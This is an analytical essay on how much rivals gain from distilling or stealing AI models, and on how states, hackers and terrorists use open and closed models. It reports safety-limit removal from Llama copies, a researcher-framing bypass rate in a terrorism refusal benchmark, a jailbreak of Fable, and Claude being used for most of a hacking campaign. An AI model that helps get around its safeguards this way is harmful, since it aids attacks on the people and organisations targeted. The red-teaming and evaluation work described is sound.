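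A country doesn't learn to build the next fighter by copying an existing one, or to build the next AI model by stealing an existing model's weights. China spent years assembling a Russian fighter, the Su-27, under licence, then broke the agreement to build its own version. At one point the Chinese version's engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original's, and in 2016 China bought 24 of an upgraded Russian model. China's AI developers are better placed than its aircraft makers were, since they already build near-frontier models.

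Models become outdated much faster than bombers, but for some uses that doesn't matter. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 followed a four-year-old design and could still have destroyed a city. If a stolen model could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, it could still do so after the developer had released a better model.

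## How much can a rival learn by querying a model?

A rival can distill a model by querying it and training another model on the answers, without the spy or break-in needed to steal the weights. The more a rival can learn this way, the less a developer protects by withholding the weights, and the less a thief gains by taking them.

Distillation is not a complete substitute for having a model's weights. A rival can't distill an unreleased model or learn from answers that a released model refuses to give.

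### What the answers are good for

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. In the original method, the model in training (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of the stronger model (the teacher). If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training reduces

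−Σ p(x) log q(x)

summed over all tokens. A customer of a closed model sees only the token that the teacher chose, x*, so a rival can only reduce

−log q(x*)

Suppose the teacher continues "The bridge is" with "closed" 70% of the time and "open" 30% of the time. The probabilities show this immediately, but a single answer shows only one of the two words. A rival who sees only answers needs more text to teach the student roughly the same thing, which works because the teacher chooses each word about as often as its probability implies.

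The most useful answers include the reasoning steps the teacher model writes before its conclusion. American companies often hide these steps, partly to prevent distillation.

A rival can also use the stronger model to filter training data. The model removes duplicates and errors from a large collection of web pages or draft answers, and the rival trains the student on the small amount of good data that remains. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind.

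The stronger model can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, and training makes its successful methods more likely. A simple program can check a sum, but some tasks are harder to grade, such as translating a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking any of its features. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that judging such work takes a very capable model.

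The student model still has to generate its own attempts. Lambert says this takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts can't replace the student's own. A rival that distils therefore still needs chips and a working training system of its own.

### Accusations and denials

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs. Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models that month but did not name the companies responsible.

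The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about four-fifths of them by MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

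On 23 April the White House's science and technology office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

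In July the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the activity. They described distillation as a core part of the companies' development strategies and said it had narrowed the gap with American models while cutting costs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. Help Net Security reports that they also disputed DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training, arguing that it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

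China's foreign ministry called the claims in the US distillation advisory unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that much of China's progress comes from American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that the controls don't work. It also argued that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, which it saw as another reason to restrict them. The American government has an interest too, because it has to defend the same controls. These interests don't make the accusations false, and several accusers with access to different records have made similar ones. But it is easier to tell from those records who queried a model than how much the queries helped.

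American companies have done the same to each other. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Some critics find the complaint hypocritical because American developers trained their models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. Whether the complaint is hypocritical doesn't affect how much a rival gains.

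### How much text did they collect?

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS gives this as the total for all three companies, but Lambert left DeepSeek out because its share was so small. The table applies his assumption to each company, along with a much lower figure for tokens per exchange.

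| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |

Agents working on long programming tasks can easily use 25,000 tokens in an exchange, while short questions use far fewer. The September advisory gives only "billions of tokens" over millions of requests, which isn't precise enough to show which assumption is right.

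The volumes matter because fine-tuning needs little text compared with pretraining. Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. He concludes that a collection as large as his estimate could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. It also might not help, because researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher model's answers makes the student model worse.

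On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek collected fewer tokens than the 6.4 billion in R1's whole fine-tuning set, and he expected the data to have a negligible effect on its next model. CNAS exaggerates when it argues that the tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed that set by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as many as R1's set, and the actual shares were far from equal. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's queries, and DeepSeek could have collected more data from other American models.

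### How much computing does it save?

The best public figures come from DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 model into Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about four billion tokens in total. The table, from Epoch AI, gives scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

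| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two. The MATH results alone therefore understate how much performance a small student loses.

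These scores show how close the students came to their teacher, but not what they could do before distillation. Epoch AI compared scores before and after, and found that distillation raised GPQA scores as much as several times more pretraining compute would, and MATH scores as much as at least hundreds of times more. It distrusts such a large difference between the two tests. DeepSeek also had full access to its teacher, including the reasoning, which an outsider querying Claude would not normally have.

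The results are more directly relevant to a weaker actor. At two bytes per weight, the largest student takes up 64 gigabytes, so a criminal group could run it on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. But the group doesn't have to distil anything, because DeepSeek published the students. A Chinese developer with a model as large as K3 doesn't have to fit its teacher's abilities into a small student, so the losses at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about its prospects.

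Ai2's Olmo 3, trained partly on distilled data, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means about a sixth of the training compute. But Ai2 made other improvements too, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation saved in that project. The figure also leaves out the compute used to produce the distilled data. Ai2 used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, whereas a company that queries Claude gets data generated on Anthropic's chips.

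OpenAI's small models suggest a similar range. GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls this comparison optimistic because the small models do quite a bit worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the roughly tenfold gap in computing several-fold but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the computing a follower needs to between a third and a sixth, the effective gap would shrink to between 3.3-fold and 1.7-fold. The saving could be larger for a company that wants only one narrow skill.

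### What that could mean in months

The following conversion is this text's own and very rough. Suppose distillation divides the computing a rival needs to match a particular model by d. Better methods divide it by a further r each year, and the rival's own supply of computing grows g times a year. Distillation then brings forward the date when the rival can match the model by

12 × ln d / ln(r × g) months

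The table uses the two values of r from the earlier calculation of training costs and an invented g of 3.

| Computing needed, divided by | Months saved if r = 3 | Months saved if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 7.4 |

If Epoch AI's guess is right, distillation could be saving Chinese developers about as much time as their entire measured lag, and without it they might trail by a year or more. Lambert believes the effect is smaller. He doesn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. If he is right, the top row of the table may be closer to the truth. The formula also assumes that distillation reduces the computing needed for the whole job, but it may help with only some stages.

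Blocking distillation makes a developer's weights more attractive to steal. Suppose a rival trails the best model by seven months with distillation and would trail by 12 without it. Stealing that model would save the rival seven months if it can distil and 12 if it can't.

### Would they do it if it didn't pay?

CNAS acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how much companies gain from distillation, and it relies partly on their behaviour as evidence. They are skilled, well-funded firms in a very competitive market, so if distillation weren't helping them, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". CNAS also notes that some Chinese researchers have described their industry as dependent on shortcuts, and it thinks China's underdeveloped market for expert-written training data gives companies a reason to get such data from American models.

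The inference is reasonable, but it depends on what distillation costs. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the 130 to 325 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would have cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or about 1 to 2% of the $141 million it spent on research computing in the year to September 2025. The company also risked losing access and facing sanctions. Even so, an expected improvement of a few per cent could have justified the expense. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that it valued the data, but not that it would have fallen far behind without it.

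*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in Interconnected (a different newsletter from Lambert's), calls the possible loss of distillation "a temporary setback" that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data. It predicts that Chinese suppliers would meet any demand for training data in China.

Lambert returned to the question in *How distillation is used today*, written after K3 came out. He thinks most of the benefit of distillation comes early in post-training, when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak. Good answers from a leading model give the developer a start, but it then has to generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning before its model comes near K3's level. He expects distillation to account for a smaller part of the result as developers do more reinforcement learning.

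He also says that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the strongest one. Ai2 and others had great difficulty making the new data work when they tried to replace their teachers with the strongest models available. If he is right, a rival may lose less than expected when an American company restricts its best model, since an older or open model could be nearly as good a teacher.

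### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable?

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026, and people soon suspected that it had learned from Claude. A screenshot showed K3 introducing itself as Claude. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that a notable share identified the model as Claude.

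Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied on 21 July that K3 came from distillation. According to UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, he credited K3's performance to two changes in its architecture and a new training method that gets the results of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. Kratsios made his accusation about Fable the next day and said the government had information to support it, but he didn't publish that information. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

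The dates cast some doubt on Kratsios's claim, but less than some sceptics thought. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) mentions doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale in the 15 days between 1 July and K3's debut. But Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, 37 days before K3 appeared. The American government then temporarily imposed export controls on it after Amazon researchers found a way around its safety limits, according to Fortune (2026). Fable returned around 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have collected some data in June, in the short period before the suspension.

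Training on the data needn't have taken long. Fine-tuning all of K3's 2.8 trillion weights on four billion tokens would take at most 6.7 × 10²² calculations, using the rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips could do that in about two days at a typical training speed. The real number would be lower, because K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

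Fable came too late to influence K3's pretraining, which for a model this size would have begun well before June. A developer that adds new example answers in July, at a later stage of training, has to repeat much of the reinforcement learning that follows and test the model again. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no effect as a teacher model for K3, though it could help later models.

Older Claude models are more plausible teachers. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February, which left Moonshot plenty of time to use them. Training on Claude's answers would also explain why K3 calls itself Claude, since a student model picks up its teacher's habits of speech. But K3 could have learned to call itself that from Claude's answers on public websites, or from another company's distilled model. We can't tell from K3's self-description which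 version of Claude was involved or how much K3 gained.

Huang's explanation doesn't exclude distillation either, because a company can improve its architecture and also train on Claude's answers. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. If that is true, some of K3's improvement may have come from extra computing power.

In *On Kimi K3*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was at least four months, and probably six, behind the best closed models. In September the three agencies repeated the accusation and alleged that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable. They may have evidence that they can't publish. On the public evidence, K3 probably learned something from Claude, but there is little reason to think that data from Fable explains why K3 is so good.

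### The experiment nobody has run

Researchers could measure the gain directly by training the same model with and without the distilled data, keeping everything else identical. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this for a leading Chinese model because they would need the model as it was before distillation, the developer's private training data, and the distilled answers, whose records are scattered among several American companies. Moonshot has published K3's weights, but they don't help much because they already include whatever K3 learned from Claude.

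The experiment would also be expensive. CNAS says the training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars now and, citing a projection by Epoch AI, will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Repeating only the post-training would cost less, but it would miss the effect of any distilled data that the developer used in pretraining. Moonshot or MiniMax could run this version with its own files, and may have done so to decide whether to keep paying for the data, but neither has much reason to publish the result.

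Controlled experiments have used smaller models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) used teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens, to predict how well a student performs with a given amount of computing. K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest of these models. The study examined distillation during pretraining, whereas Lambert thinks Chinese developers gain most from it early in post-training.

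Comparing finished models is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if programming skill is easier to copy than abstract puzzle-solving. CNAS notes that the pattern would also appear if Chinese developers had focused their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

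## What have adversaries done with open models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, so nobody has to distil one. Armed forces, hackers and propagandists have used such models since 2023, and some have left traces in patents, purchase notices and malicious software. Most of these records show that somebody used a model or wanted to, but not that it gave them an advantage.

### ChatBIT

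In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, and from civilian universities published a paper on ChatBIT. They had built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer military questions and analyse publicly available information. The paper drew little notice abroad until that November, when Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on it for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

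It isn't clear which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* describes it as the first version. Meta released Llama 2 openly, but the first LLaMA leaked, so ChatBIT may have been built on a leaked model.

The researchers trained the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models learn from. Her comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the pretraining, and fine-tuning takes far less data. DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to distil R1 into its small models. Training on 100,000 dialogues could well teach a model military vocabulary and the usual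 form of a good answer, but would probably improve its reasoning less.

According to the paper, ChatBIT outperformed models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the researchers didn't explain how they defined performance. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identifies the comparison model as Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama of the same size. The 90% figure came from Vicuna's developers, who had asked GPT-4 to grade Vicuna's answers against those of the ordinary ChatGPT. Beating a free model of that size falls far short of rivalling GPT-4.

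The tests also favored ChatBIT. The researchers scored answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues will tend to share more phrases with a military reference answer even if its analysis is no better. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong, but an analyst could have found the correct answer with a search engine.

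Pomfret and Pang could not establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service, although the Foundation for American Innovation, discussing their report, wrote that the Chinese army had already deployed it. The researchers who built ChatBIT described strategic planning and command decisions as uses to explore in future.

### Did they need Llama?

According to *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), Meta replied that "a single, and outdated" version of an American model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American ones. Some members of Congress disagreed and called for export controls on models.

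Meta was right that the model was outdated. By November 2024 China had much better ones, and Just Security concludes that the army's use of such an old Llama was no threat. But the researchers must have chosen their model well before then, so Llama should be compared with the other models they could have downloaded in 2023. The Chinese company Baichuan published a model with 13 billion weights that July, and Alibaba published a Qwen model with 14 billion in September. A team that started with the leaked LLaMA in March would have gained four to six months over one that waited for a Chinese model of that size. ChatBIT's makers didn't publish until the following year, so they may have gained nothing. They might also have had a Chinese military model to work from. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, an article in the newsletter China: Technosphere, dates the first one to 2023, though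 this is thin evidence.

Meta was wrong to say "single", because Cheung describes several other Chinese projects that used Llama, including research on policing and on simulated troops for military exercises. In another, the state aircraft maker AVIC simulated the jamming of enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the general settings, and a program trained by reinforcement learning made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the simulation's jamming score by about 25 to 31%.

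That is the closest these records come to a measured advantage, but the researchers measured it in their own simulation, using a score they designed. They did not repeat the simulation with a Chinese model in place of Llama, so the result doesn't show what Llama in particular contributed. Cheung concludes that Chinese adaptations of Llama are improving the country's defences, but his examples show only that Chinese researchers have tried hard to use Llama for this purpose.

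A patent application suggests that the researchers behind ChatBIT could have managed without Llama. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes the application, which one of the centres behind ChatBIT filed in December 2024. The filing covers a system for turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and it mentions Llama alongside ChatGLM, Qwen and a Baichuan model. An engineer who thought only Llama could do the job would probably have said so. The list doesn't prove that all these models would have worked equally well, though, because inventors have a legal reason to draft patents broadly.

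None of this answers the Foundation for American Innovation's objection to Meta's future releases, which might be well ahead of anything Chinese developers had.

### China's armed forces turn to DeepSeek

Chinese military buyers soon had a domestic model they wanted in DeepSeek. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, while only one referred to Qwen. For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick searched thousands of military purchasing documents from three years and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. The table gives examples from both sources.

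| Date | Organisation | What it wanted or announced | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Norinco, a state arms maker | A support vehicle that drives itself at 50 km/h | DeepSeek |
| March 2025 | A military unit in Anhui | A training network for cyber operations, with automated attacks | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | A military research laboratory | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
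| May 2025 | Xi'an Technological University | Assessment of 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds | DeepSeek |
| August 2025 | A military unit | Translation, document writing and flight-path analysis | DeepSeek |

We know very little about whether any of these systems work. A tender describes what a buyer wants, and Reuters couldn't establish that all the products existed. The Xi'an researchers' claim is hard to believe as stated. They said human planners would need 48 hours for the same 10,000 scenarios, or about 17 seconds each. No staff could properly assess a battle in that time, so the comparison must involve something much shallower than real planning.

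The numbers are also small. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million over the period at that rate. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese defence purchasing records, but only three likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence work. Secret purchases wouldn't appear in either count.

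Some Chinese military researchers have doubts about DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation reports that experts at an artillery and air-defence academy considered R1 too large for small drones and preferred V3 as more compact, although the two models have the same number of weights. They also found that V3 sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Researchers at other institutes complained that response times varied and that tests used too few samples to be reliable.

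American models still have some role. The "DeepSeek-70B" that the military laboratory requested is almost certainly a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's answers. If so, the laboratory requested a partly American model under a Chinese name. But Alibaba had published a Qwen model of about the same size, so losing access to the Llama-based model would have been only an inconvenience.

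When the Chinese military uses DeepSeek, it is using a model from its own country, not an adversary's. The tenders matter here because they show what the Chinese military can use if American developers stop publishing their models, and the months formula needs that value. McFaul and Bresnick argue that restricting chips would slow Chinese AI companies and, through them, the military, because many of these Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* also warns that looser chip controls would help China modernise its military. If they are right, the Chinese military may now benefit more from American chips than from American model weights.

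### Groups that cannot build their own

Weaker actors should have more to gain, since they have no domestic developer comparable to DeepSeek. They also publish fewer papers, so their use of open models is harder to document. The best-documented case of malicious software using an open model is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. LAMEHUG sent written requests to a Qwen model on the sharing site Hugging Face, then ran the commands the model returned to collect documents and information about the victim's computer.

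APT28 is part of Russian intelligence, but Russia has no model comparable to the American and Chinese leaders, so in this case the group is closer to a weaker actor than to a rival state. It gained little from Qwen, because its programmers could have written the same commands into the software themselves, as hackers have done for decades. Commands freshly generated by Qwen might be harder for security software to recognise, but nobody has shown that they helped APT28 steal anything it would otherwise have missed.

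Russian propagandists seem to have gained something else, a model that no American company could monitor or switch off. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a network of fake news websites, was writing its articles with its own copies of Llama 3, from which someone had removed the restrictions. The network had previously relied on OpenAI's models. Llama was probably no better at writing fake news than those models, so the months formula would not count CopyCop's gain.

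For Iran and North Korea, the public evidence mostly concerns closed models. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian state hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the government-backed groups it tracked. North Koreans used Gemini to research jobs and draft cover letters, apparently to get work at Western companies under false identities. Google found that the hackers were working faster but saw no sign that they had developed new capabilities. Either country's hackers could do most of this with an open model, and perhaps they do. No company would have a record of that use like the one Google has for Gemini, because people can run downloaded weights without reporting back to the developer.

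The evidence on criminals is also thin, apart from the DeepSeek-assisted attacks that CrowdStrike found in 14 countries. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) that used the smaller version of gpt-oss. The program was a prototype built by academics at New York University. It showed that such software is possible, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

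Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. It links them to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 tools. The count doesn't separate open models from closed ones, and the attacks might have succeeded without AI.

Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make existing methods more efficient without transforming them, because terrorists have always preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism's director agrees that terrorists prefer such tools but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that an open model without safety limits, running on a private computer, is cheap and adaptable, and that no provider can see what its owner asks. I find this a persuasive reason why terrorists might choose an open model over a closed one, but it doesn't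 establish that either kind makes them much more dangerous.

### What a refusal test can show

In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism piloted a benchmark that measures whether models will help terrorists. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It tested 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed. The testers put each question to a model once, with no follow-up, and varied whether the user stated a harmful purpose, a benign one such as research, or none.

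| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search | About a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Warnings followed by the requested content | 15% |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by two models without safety training | 89% and 100% |

The third of answers that gave meaningful help includes some from the two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. Those two were 7% of the models, so if every model answered the same number of questions, the share without them would still be at least about 28%.

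The pilot improved on many misuse studies by comparing the models' answers with what a competent person could have found online in a comparable time. For each question, the testers used software to run the equivalent web searches, then graded the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond this baseline. Nine gave accurate and usable instructions.

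But a single open release should be compared with other open models rather than with web search, because a terrorist in 2026 could already choose among dozens of them. The pilot tested enough models to make that comparison, but its headline figures don't include it. Nor do those figures show that open models are generally more willing to help than closed ones. The safest models tested were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind.

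Tech Against Terrorism calls all its figures lower bounds, since real users rephrase a question when a model refuses. That is a reasonable claim about how willing the models are to help, but it doesn't show that the figures are lower bounds on the danger. The pilot's testers graded the models' answers and didn't watch anybody try to use them. A person with correct instructions can still fail to carry out an attack for lack of materials, skill or nerve.

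### Testing the worst case before release

Refusal rates matter less for an open model because its users can retrain it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore simulated an attacker by retraining the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the best open models already available.

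Comparing the model with open models is a good way to measure added risk, because any lead it has over them is an estimate of what a well-informed attacker would gain from its release.

The retrained gpt-oss fell short of o3 overall. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on one biology test, which covered troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier.

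For a fair comparison, OpenAI would need to retrain the rival open models as heavily as its own, since an attacker could do that too. Otherwise some of the difference comes from the retraining. OpenAI also assumed an attacker with plenty of skill and computing power. Zhang wants developers to specify which attacker they have in mind, including its technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A small terrorist cell might have none of these, so OpenAI's result is closer to an upper limit on what such a group could do with the model. A state could come nearer to that limit, but it is also more likely to have a substitute for the model.

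The results are now out of date, because both the closed and the open models in the comparison have much stronger successors. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It completed 17 on average, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5. K3 also beat the earlier open model GLM-5.2 in that evaluation, so its release probably did give attackers a more capable model than they could already download. OpenAI had found little sign that gpt-oss did so. But the institutes tested the version that Moonshot offered to customers, with its safety training intact, and didn't retrain it as an attacker might. A retrained K3 could be more capable.

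Less is known about biology. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Moonshot published K3's weights five months later, and K3 was about as capable overall as American models from February or March. But general ability is a poor guide to skill in biology, and Moonshot reported no biology benchmarks for K3. Repeating OpenAI's test on K3, with GLM-5.2 as the comparison, would be much more informative than anything published so far.

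### Espionage with a closed model

The most striking known case of AI-assisted hacking involved a model whose weights had not been released. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude mostly used ordinary hacking tools, and it made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

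This is strong evidence that the group used Claude and reasonable evidence that Claude saved labour, though all of it comes from the company that sells Claude. We don't know how many of the same organisations the group would have broken into without AI if it had used more people, which a state-sponsored group can usually find.

The group could have run DeepSeek or Qwen on its own machines, where no American company would have been watching, but it used Claude and got caught. It may have found Claude easier to set up, or it may have judged that the open models of the time weren't good enough. AISI's measurements fit the second explanation, since open models released in the first nine months of 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks. As open models improve, a group like this has less reason to risk detection by using a closed one.

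Chinese military researchers had already considered using American models whose weights were private. Haver describes a June 2024 patent application in which the army's War Research Institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to help build a database of political and economic events.

Because the hackers used a model that Anthropic hosted, the company was able to close their accounts, warn the affected organisations and study how the attack had worked. If the hackers had used downloaded weights, their victims might have noticed the intrusions, but no developer could have traced them to a model or cut the hackers off. Much of what we know about the misuse of AI comes from companies that can see their customers' queries, so open models may play a larger part in attacks than the public record suggests.

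## What do developers and their countries gain from open release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model and gives competitors a product that cost millions of dollars to make. Firms still do this, and some governments encourage it, because they expect to benefit. Some of the benefit goes to the firm and its country, but much of it goes to anyone with enough chips to run the model, including adversaries.

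### Why a firm gives a model away

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers why a company might publish research that its competitors can copy. It discusses source code and scientific ideas, and appeared two years before the dispute over GPT-2's weights. One reason is that a company doing original research keeps staff who can understand other people's research. Another is that competitors need time to copy an idea, so its originator has a short monopoly even without legal protection. The second reason is weak for weights, because anyone with the right hardware can run a published model within an hour.

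A firm may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. It profits even if other mines copy the method, because it owns some of that ore. Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's data centres likewise become more valuable as open models spread. Webster suggests that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models might buy more of its cloud services. A start-up such as Moonshot has more trouble making money from an open model, because any company with enough chips can sell access to it.

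Openness also helps companies recruit. Talented young researchers like to publish because it shows future employers what they can do, so a company that wants to hire them has reason to let them. According to Webster, Chinese start-ups saw the attention DeepSeek received and learned that an open release could help them find investors as well as staff.

A developer can also benefit from the free work that outsiders do on a published model. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the releasing company benefits from "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself", which is particularly useful when it is trying to catch an incumbent. The engineers who adapted vLLM to run Kimi K3 did some work that Moonshot would otherwise have had to do or pay for. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, but the count doesn't show how many contained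 anything that Alibaba could use in its next version.

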